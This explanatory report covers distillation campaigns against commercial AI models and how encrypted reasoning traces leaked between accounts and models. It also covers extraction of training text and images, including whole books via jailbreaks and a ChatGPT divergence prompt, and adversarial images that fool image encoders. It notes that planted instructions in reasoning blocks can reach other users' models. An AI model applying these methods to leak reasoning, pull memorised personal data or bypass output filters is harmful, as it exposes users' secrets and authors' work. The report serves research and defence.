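In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
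| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding, use of tools | Request metadata, signs in the infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax was responsible for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

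The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy ordinary customer might also reach. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through proxy services that resell access. These services run large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic from other customers.

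Two of the laboratories were already trying to obtain Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces something like a reasoning trace without access to the real one. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct the actual traces.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions and that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Its announcement describes the evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also used the findings to support export controls on chips, which it already favoured.

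The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had collected billions of tokens by sending millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them.

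### How much the copying explains

The agencies and Anthropic both call distillation a legitimate technique. They object to the fraudulent accounts, the proxies and the efforts to bypass providers' controls. Researchers have relied on distillation too. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February announcement, points out that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini.

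It is harder to say how much Chinese laboratories gained, which Interconnects treats as the core question. Even some strong critics of the practice don't present it as the whole explanation for Chinese progress. Just Security, a law and policy publication, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report, presents the campaigns as a national security threat but also credits Chinese developers with a strong base of talent, energy and data. It describes chip smuggling and remote use of foreign hardware as other ways round export controls.

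The amount of copied data supports the view that distillation is only part of the explanation. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. That is far too little to replace a model's early training, but it could matter a great deal in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools. To measure the contribution, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, and only the laboratories can do that.

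### Encrypted reasoning that worked in the wrong conversation

A reasoning model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. To avoid the expense of storing it, providers returned it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sent back with the next request. The encryption hid the contents and let the provider detect any changes.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this design exposed the reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The attack exploited where providers would accept a block, without breaking the encryption. Earlier work by Green had shown that customers could replay blocks out of order or in a different session, and each provider appeared to use a single key for all blocks. Panfilov and colleagues found that a block from one user's account also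 worked in another's, and that a block from one model often worked with another of the same company's models.

This flexibility had legitimate uses, such as letting customers edit a conversation or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. As of July 2026, any Gemini model in the tests could use the reasoning of any other, and the GPT-5.6 series could use that of earlier GPT generations. Claude models could also read one another's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's. That exception suggests providers could have been stricter without giving up the whole design.

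When a user sends back an encrypted block of reasoning, the provider decrypts it and places the reasoning in the model's input. Keeping the reasoning secret then depends on the model not repeating it and on filters that check the output. Providers had trained their most capable models to keep their reasoning private but had protected cheaper models in the same family much less. An attacker could therefore get a cheaper model to reveal what a more capable one had written. The attacker needed only an ordinary API account and a compatible model, not the weights or the encryption key.

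Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to check the recovered text against, so they compared lengths. For each of 120 programming problems, they compared the number of reasoning tokens the API reported with the number in the recovered text. The two numbers were close for most problems on every model they tested. This rules out a short summary, but not a loose paraphrase of similar length. The recovered text was also more detailed than the official summaries, and some of it contained credentials and personal details that didn't appear in the visible input. A model that was only guessing at the reasoning would be unlikely to produce those details.

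The privacy problem affected people who had no connection with distillation. Software developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI tools, and the logs include encrypted blocks that the developers can't read. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. Genuine user sessions alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Some people had removed sensitive data from the readable part of a log without knowing a copy remained in the encrypted part. In other cases, the information came from the model's stored memory of the user and never appeared in the prompt.

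The flaw also let attackers recover harmful information when a model refused a dangerous request in its visible answer but worked through some of the harmful details in its hidden reasoning. An attacker could also plant instructions inside a block and publish the block in a log. Anyone who reused the log would then pass the instructions to their own model without seeing them.

Panfilov and colleagues disclosed the flaw to the providers and proposed cryptographic and system-level fixes. The basic fix is to tie each block to its origin, for example by decrypting it only for the model that produced it and only in the same conversation. Customers would then be less free to edit conversations and change models.

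### The July campaign against OpenAI

At least one group had exploited a weakness of this kind before the paper appeared. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in the first week of July. The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and had a model write it out in readable form. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or enter a database.

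More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI did not say in the report how many succeeded. It judged that people connected with Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, were at the core of the operation. The day before the surge, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that technology offered a way to solve the distillation problem, as Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports.

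OpenAI then changed how its API handles reasoning. With GPT-6.2, it ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if anyone alters an earlier message. It also prevents older, less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning. The design still had gaps that autumn. In *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the security company Xint had found another flaw that exposed raw reasoning through the API.

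Anthropic made similar changes. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### How well the new defences work

The other defences try to stop a model from revealing its reasoning when someone asks for it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which appeared on 20 November 2026, describes several layers. OpenAI trains its models on past successful attacks so that they recognise and refuse such requests, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check what users send and what the model returns. The output check also covers the values a model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak through those even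 if the written answer contained none.

OpenAI tested these defences with six attacking models, which had access only to what an outside user sees and could change tactics in response to the replies. Attempts to extract the reasoning about an earlier question succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. If the rates for earlier questions had applied to the 16,000 requests of 24 and 25 July, the attackers would have obtained 8,640 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra.

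Both the model and the defences changed in this comparison, so OpenAI can't attribute the whole fall to either. The company has since begun to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. The test covers only the methods that the six attacking models produced, and Xint's discovery in October shows that outsiders may find others.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that the company's new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. The measure was the number of reasoning tokens extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This estimate comes from real traffic, so it is closer to what matters than a laboratory test, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers had moved to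 a method that Anthropic couldn't recognise, the measured amount would fall even though the copying continued.

Measures against copying also affect legitimate customers. Developers often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool results. With OpenAI's newer models, these edits discard the later reasoning, so the model has to think again. This takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI offers its own compression function to avoid this. Anthropic estimates that its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. OpenAI's November account gives no comparable error rate.

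Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. It acknowledged that doing nothing would be easier for a company. In Senate testimony in April 2026, Helen Toner said that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use (Toner, 2026). Hiding reasoning also removes a warning sign that users and auditors could watch for. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) raises this objection on behalf of paying customers.

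### Whether a copier needs the real traces

This effort is worthwhile only if training on the real traces produces a better model than training on summaries. OpenAI tested this by training two students from the same starting model. The teacher, an Astra-class model, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student trained on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the exact traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

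OpenAI scored the students on two cybersecurity tests and varied how many tokens they could use. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as web browsers.

| Test | Stage | Token limit | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
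| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With plenty of tokens, the student that had seen exact traces did better on both tests. With few tokens, the other student did better on ExploitBench. One possible reason is that the first student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens, while the other had learned a more compressed style. OpenAI concluded that exact traces pass on skills that go beyond the original tasks, and that protecting them limits how much ability a copier can gain.

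In September, before OpenAI published these results, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that earlier studies, including an evaluation in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, measured the student immediately after distillation, whereas a serious competitor would keep training it.

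Further training matters because reinforcement learning can build on occasional successes. Suppose a student can solve a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts during reinforcement learning. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 per cent, so there is rarely a success to reinforce. If distillation first raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. The teacher's examples therefore only have to make the student succeed occasionally, and rough examples may be enough for that.

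Javaheri and colleagues found that in mathematics, reinforcement learning almost always raised a model's accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did. But distillation did more to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts would be correct. The most accurate models were trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning.

They explain the difference through the distillation loss, which heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher is likely to write. If a teacher divides its probability equally between two correct solutions, a student that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 never makes a mistake, but its average loss is 2.31. A student that gives each of them 0.4, and 0.2 to wrong answers, has an average loss of 0.92. Distillation therefore tends to produce students that can find more solutions but make more mistakes, and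 reinforcement learning then removes many of the mistakes.

Javaheri and colleagues first tested summaries on open models, whose real traces were available for comparison. The teacher had 14 billion parameters and the student, a Llama model, had 3 billion. Another model summarized the teacher's reasoning, describing each step and the key results but leaving out the full derivations. A weak model then expanded the summaries into full-length traces. These only had to be about as useful for training as the originals, even if they differed from them.

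Immediately after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than the one trained on real traces. After reinforcement learning, they scored almost the same on the two harder sets of mathematics problems, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation. On an easier set, training on expanded summaries sometimes caused the student to forget more of what it already knew.

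The team then repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries their APIs return. For Claude and GPT, they obtained the full traces with a variant of Panfilov's method and again found similar performance after reinforcement learning. Google had already fixed the flaw in Gemini, so they had no full traces to compare with its summaries.

### Why the two experiments disagree

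OpenAI's weaker student trained on the summaries as they were, while Javaheri's trained on traces that another model had rebuilt from summaries. OpenAI therefore measured how much a copier loses by using summaries directly, but not how much of that loss would remain if the copier spent a little more to expand them. Javaheri and colleagues showed that expansion can make up the loss, but only for students with at most 3 billion parameters, and only in mathematics.

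The students in OpenAI's experiment may also have needed more reinforcement learning. The light round narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8 points, as Javaheri and colleagues might have predicted, but the gap on ExploitBench widened from 6.4 to 9.8 points. These two results don't show whether a longer round would have closed either gap. OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training methods.

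The type of task probably matters too. A good summary of a mathematical proof contains most of its ideas, and a weak model can often fill in the algebra. A long search for a software flaw includes many failed experiments and small observations, and a summary has to leave most of them out. Earlier work described in *TraceForge* provides some evidence for this kind of difference. A method named Trace Inversion generated artificial traces that were better for training than answers alone, and in some settings better than the original traces. Its results were weaker for coding, where the style and format of the artificial traces didn't match.

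For mathematics, a provider that hides the traces but publishes good summaries seems to give a determined copier most of what they need. For long cybersecurity tasks, hiding the exact traces probably slows copying, and OpenAI's figures suggest a difference of about 8 to 10 percentage points when the copier uses the summaries directly. That protection could still be worthwhile, because a student model doesn't necessarily learn the teacher's refusals along with its skills. Hiding traces also keeps passwords and other secrets in the reasoning from reaching the reader, which is useful regardless of distillation.

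### Other ways to prevent copying

A provider could make the summaries less informative, or also remove steps from the answers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for a mathematical proof. A researcher and a copier might send the same request, and leaving out steps would make the answer less useful to both. The researcher could then switch to one of several competing providers.

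Another idea, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's text so that a student learns badly from it. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. All three held the student back immediately after distillation, but reinforcement learning then almost eliminated the effect of the two weaker ones, leaving only the strongest effective. Even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

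Refusing to answer questions in a narrow, dangerous field has a better record. A rival reportedly tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking abilities, but failed because safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries. The provider had withheld the answers as well as the reasoning, so the rival had nothing to train on. Legitimate security researchers lose those answers too, but that is easier to justify in a field where the answers could do serious harm.

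For most other subjects, providers have to look for patterns across many requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the methods distillers use to obtain reasoning all have harmless uses too, so providers can seldom identify a distiller from a single request. Thousands of similar requests from connected accounts are stronger evidence. In September, Javaheri and colleagues wrote that providers could probably detect such campaigns only afterwards. Anthropic has since reported banning some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, and OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. A ban stops an account from collecting more answers, but the copier keeps the ones it already has.

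## Extracting training data from language and image models

Competitors distil a model by collecting new answers from it. Someone with the same kind of account can also extract training text word for word, such as a stranger's email signature or most of a novel. This text comes from the model's weights, whereas the personal data in leaked reasoning traces came from users' sessions.

### Memorisation and three kinds of attack

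A model has memorised a passage if training on that passage made the model give it an unusually high probability. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorisation from extraction, in which the model writes the passage out. Someone who has the weights can find memorised text that the model would almost never write.

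Attackers may want three things. Verbatim extraction recovers the training text or picture itself. Membership inference only tests whether a given item was in the training set, but this can still be harmful if, for example, everyone in the set had the same illness. Attackers use property inference to learn facts about the data as a whole, such as the share of records that describe women or the websites the text came from.

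Researchers usually count text as extracted if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, match the training data exactly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose that length after comparing a large training set with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, the longest overlap they found was 25 tokens, so they doubled that number. For images, researchers set a maximum pixel distance between the copy and the original.

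A membership attack gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents were in the training set. An attack that catches half the members with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent flags 500 members and 99,900 other documents, which makes it nearly useless. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it flags the same 500 members and only 999 others. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent or lower. Some also give the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member and is 0.5 for guessing.

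In a typical test of property inference, researchers take models trained on data with, say, 20 or 50 per cent women and count how often the attacker picks the right percentage.

### What alignment hid in ChatGPT

Before 2023, researchers had confirmed only about 600 extracted passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because someone had to search the web for each one. Nasr and colleagues automated the check by generating a billion tokens from each of nine open models and searching the models' public training data for matches. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences of 50 tokens, which showed that the older extraction methods had worked far better than anyone had been able to confirm.

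ChatGPT seemed to be an exception. Only 0.02 per cent of 50 million tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.85 per cent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a similar model without the chat format. Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant and to decline some requests, appeared to have almost eliminated copying.

Nasr and colleagues then found a type of prompt that made the model stop writing in a conversational style and produce text like that of an ordinary web page. With this type of prompt, it produced training data about 150 times as often. The researchers suspected that the prompt acted like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model starts a new document unrelated to the earlier text.

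The team spent $200 on API fees and recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others contained computer code, whole poems and a bitcoin address. Of the 15,000 outputs the team checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained some that the model had memorised. The team estimated by statistical extrapolation that at least 1.5 million sequences could be extracted, but thought the true number was probably in the hundreds of millions.

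OpenAI had not published the training set, so the team built a 9-terabyte substitute from four public collections of web text. The search index took up 45 terabytes, and the evaluation ran for three weeks on one large machine. A match of 50 tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so this method rarely produces false alarms, but it misses any training text outside the four collections. The team also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, whereas the automatic check had found 70.

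They also tested whether an ordinary audit would have revealed the problem. They gave the chat model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. It completed only 3.5 per cent exactly, while the instruct model completed 75 per cent. An auditor who used the chat model normally would therefore have missed most of the text it was known to have memorised. Access to the original model, before alignment, would probably have exposed the problem.

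As far as the team knew, the attack worked only on gpt-3.5-turbo. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. The attack required an account and some money, but no access to the model's weights, probabilities or training data.

### Pictures and their duplicates

An image generator starts from random noise, so it normally produces a different picture each time for the same caption. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues used this variation to detect memorised pictures. They generated 500 pictures for each caption and flagged the caption if at least ten were nearly identical.

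The researchers mainly attacked Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million images. They used the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images to generate 175 million pictures, of which 94 matched a training image within their distance threshold. After inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye, they reported a total of 109, although the 13 extra images they mention would make it 107. Most of the extracted images showed a recognisable person.

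Nearly all the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, partly because the search had concentrated on duplicates. The team also tried to extract unusual images with few close neighbours. They extracted none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion, but 3 of 500 from Imagen, a larger Google model, and each of those three had appeared only once in Imagen's training set. Duplication greatly increases the risk of memorisation but isn't necessary for it.

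The type of model also affects how many training images it reproduces. The team generated about a million images from each of several existing models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images. Two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training images, while five generative adversarial networks reproduced between 49 and 150. A diffusion model learns by reconstructing the training images, whereas the generator in an adversarial network never receives them directly.

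Unlike the attack on ChatGPT, this one relied heavily on the training set, which the researchers needed to find the duplicates and their captions and to check the results. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out this reliance on outside information. If the captions had been secret, the attacker would have had to guess them, which is easy for a famous person's portrait and much harder for an ordinary snapshot.

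### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. They moved through each book in small steps, giving the model 50 tokens at a time. They then multiplied the probabilities the model assigned to the book's next 50 tokens to get p, the probability that it would continue with exactly those tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is strict, since a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 80 per cent would reach only 0.0014 per cent. Anyone with the weights can compute p in a single pass through the model, without generating thousands of continuations to look for a match.

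Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers got it to produce a near-perfect copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book from the first few words.

Commercial chatbots have additional safeguards, and their users can't see the probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a short piece from the beginning of a book and relied on the model for the rest. Since they couldn't check the training sets, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. Their results for *Harry Potter* were:

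| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models and each figure comes from one run, so the table doesn't rank the models by safety. *Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. Most of the team's attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. As expected, the team recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training.

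GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues warn that it may still have memorised the remaining chapters. A later paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), supports this warning for commercial models in general. It reports that some models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of certain books after fine-tuning on other material.

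### What probabilities and weights add

An attacker can sometimes extract a book that a model has memorised thoroughly using only the model's text output. Access to the weights makes extraction easier and more reliable, because the attacker can choose how the model selects each token and search for the most probable continuation. Weights help much more with text that the model has memorised only faintly.

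Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, examined how high a probability has to be before it indicates memorisation. They compare each passage with similar text that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. If N unseen passages serve as controls and k of them score at least as high as the suspect passage, then:

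p-value = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If none of the 999 controls scores as high, the p-value is 0.001. A researcher who claims memorisation only at that level will make a false claim for at most one in 1,000 comparable unseen passages.

Correctly completing a short passage is often weak evidence that a model has memorised it. OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model, correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.54 per cent of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also for 1.84 per cent of passages it had never seen. The model could therefore have produced about a quarter of the apparent extractions without memorising them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues criticise several earlier studies for using short passages, or prompts that gave away the answer.

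For books and 50-token continuations, however, unseen text had such low probabilities that the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B fell as low as 10⁻²⁷. At a billion continuations a second, it would take about 30 billion years on average to generate a passage with that probability. Someone with access to the probabilities could still show that the model had memorised the passage. This evidence is valuable to an auditor, or to an author in a copyright case, but it is of little use to someone trying to steal the text, because the model would almost never generate it.

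### Why membership inference often fails

Membership inference relies on differences in loss, which can be large in a small model that has trained on the same images many times. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* tested the LiRA attack on CIFAR-10. To test an image, the attacker trains many similar models, some with the image and some without it, then checks which group the target model's loss on that image resembles. LiRA identified 71 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, averaging over repeated measurements and altered versions of each image raised the true-positive rate from 7 to 44 per cent. The attacker needed access to the model's internals to measure the loss.

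Large language models give a much weaker signal. They train on trillions of tokens and may train on a given document only once or a few times, so that document has little effect on their loss. Many other documents contain similar text. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that existing attacks on such pretraining data do no better than guessing under rigorous tests.

Some earlier attacks had looked more successful. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes many of these results to mismatched test sets. For example, if all the members are old articles and all the non-members are new, an attack can score well by recognising the date.

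Membership inference works slightly better with more compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters, training the comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Training enough comparison models to attack a leading commercial model would be far more expensive.

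Fine-tuned models are easier targets because developers often train them with several passes over a small dataset. These datasets are also often more sensitive, since a company might use customer emails or medical notes. Some work suggests that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, reduces memorisation.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, conclude from earlier research that membership inference is only marginally stronger on open-weight models than on closed ones. The three works they cite date from 2019 to 2023, so the evidence is rather old for current language models. But the finding makes sense, because these attacks mainly need the model's loss on a text, which a customer can calculate if the API returns log-probabilities for that text. An API that returns only generated text gives the attacker less information.

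### The defences and what they cost

Removing duplicates from the training data is the simplest defence, but it helps less than the results on Stable Diffusion might suggest. When *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the data, the number of extracted images fell by 23 per cent, from 1,280 to 986. The researchers expected a larger benefit for models trained on web-scale data, where duplication is more closely linked to extraction.

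Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of the language model Pythia 6.9B, one of which was trained on deduplicated data. Both had an estimated 6.76 million extractable sequences, and the deduplicated version produced memorised text slightly more often. They attributed this to the coarse method of deduplication, which left many repeated passages in place. A finer search takes more computing. Even for Stable Diffusion's images, comparing every pair pixel by pixel was impractical, so researchers compared short numerical summaries.

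Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by a single record, and let M be the training procedure. For any set S of possible resulting models, the procedure must satisfy:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

In practice, the guarantee usually allows a small extra term. A low ε means one record can hardly affect the result. It also limits membership inference, because the true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no attack can identify more than about 2.7 per cent of members. The guarantee weakens for text that appears in many records, so it works best with deduplication.

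Differentially private training usually limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to every training step. This makes the model less accurate and sometimes causes training to fail. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues couldn't train their CIFAR-10 diffusion models this way even with ε around 50, where e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹ and the guarantee provides almost no privacy. They note that others have trained small diffusion models with differential privacy without a substantial loss of quality, so the failure may not apply to every design.

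Output filters block answers that match protected text, without changing the model. They are cheaper than retraining, but the provider needs a searchable copy of everything it wants to protect. An exact-match filter misses passages with a few words changed, while a looser filter blocks more legitimate quotations. Ahmed and colleagues bypassed Google's filter against reciting copyrighted material by changing their requests and settings.

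A filter also protects only the provider's own service because, as Zingg and colleagues point out, nobody can enforce one on a downloaded model. The same problem affects small image models that people fine-tune on a few personal pictures and share online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) extracts training pictures from such models and notes that safeguards applied during generation don't weaken the attack when the full weights are available.

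### What withholding the training set achieves

Keeping the training set secret did not stop the attacks on ChatGPT or the commercial models that reproduced books. The researchers needed only a prompt or the opening of a published book to start. Secrecy did make it harder to prove that the output was training data. Nasr and colleagues had to assemble 9 terabytes of text for comparison, and still missed more than half of the matches that a web search found. Anyone who owns a copy of a book can check whether a model has reproduced it, but if a private email address appears nowhere else online, an outsider can't tell whether the model memorised it or invented it.

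An attacker has the same difficulty, but may not need certainty. In the ChatGPT study, 85.8 per cent of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information did, so a scammer could try them all. The person whose data leaked, or a court, needs better evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two US copyright cases, the judges found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown substantial extraction of their work.

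Outsiders can also infer some of what is in a secret dataset. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* searched two web collections, totalling over 8 trillion tokens, for the book passages it had extracted. About 61 per cent of the passages were missing from both, but 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. This suggests that the developers trained on complete books, though the evidence is circumstantial and doesn't identify the copies they used. A developer legally required to outline its training data may therefore reveal little that a determined researcher couldn't work out.

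Keeping the training set secret still protects the material that the model hasn't memorised, which is most of it. Publishing the dataset would let anyone search all of it for names, medical details or copyrighted work, whereas an extraction attack reaches only the part the model can reproduce.

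## Altered images that mislead image generators

Evasion attacks use the kind of model details that extraction attacks obtain. For a generator that accepts pictures, the most useful detail is often the encoder, which turns a picture into a latent code. An attacker who has the encoder can alter a photograph slightly so that the generator treats it as a different one. Artists and photographers use the same method to stop people from editing or imitating their work.

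### Pictures that turn into other pictures

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a hypothetical attack on two people who use a variational autoencoder to compress images. The sender encodes each image and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes to rebuild the image. The attacker has a copy of the model but can't interfere with the transmission, so they put an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture and sends it, but the receiver's decoder produces an image of a request to pay money into the attacker's account. A similar attack might work against a surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it.

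The team compared three ways of computing the altered picture. In the simplest, the attacker trains a small classifier on latent codes, then changes the picture until the classifier misclassifies its code. This lets the attacker reuse any existing attack on classifiers.

Another attack uses the model's training loss, which normally measures how far a reconstruction is from the original. The attacker replaces the original in the loss with the reconstruction of a target picture, then changes the input until the output matches that reconstruction. Every step requires a full pass through the encoder and decoder.

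The latent attack leaves out the decoder. The attacker encodes the target picture once to get its code z_t, then solves:

minimise λ · ‖x − x\*‖ + ‖z_t − E(x\*)‖ over x\*

Here x is the original picture, x\* the altered one and E the encoder. The first term is the distance between the two pictures, which keeps the change small. The second is the distance between the code of the altered picture and the code the attacker wants. Increasing the constant λ makes the change less visible but weakens the attack. If the codes match closely, the decoder will produce something close to the target, because the code is its only input.

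| Attack | Parts of the model it uses | Mean size of change (MNIST / SVHN) | Seconds per 1,000 pictures (MNIST / SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added classifier | Encoder | 3.36 / 1.77 | 277 / 274 |
| Model's own loss | Encoder and decoder | 3.68 / 2.36 | 734 / 895 |
| Latent code | Encoder | 2.96 / 2.80 | 236 / 242 |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The size of the change is the Euclidean (ℓ₂) distance between the original and altered images.

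### How often the attacks worked

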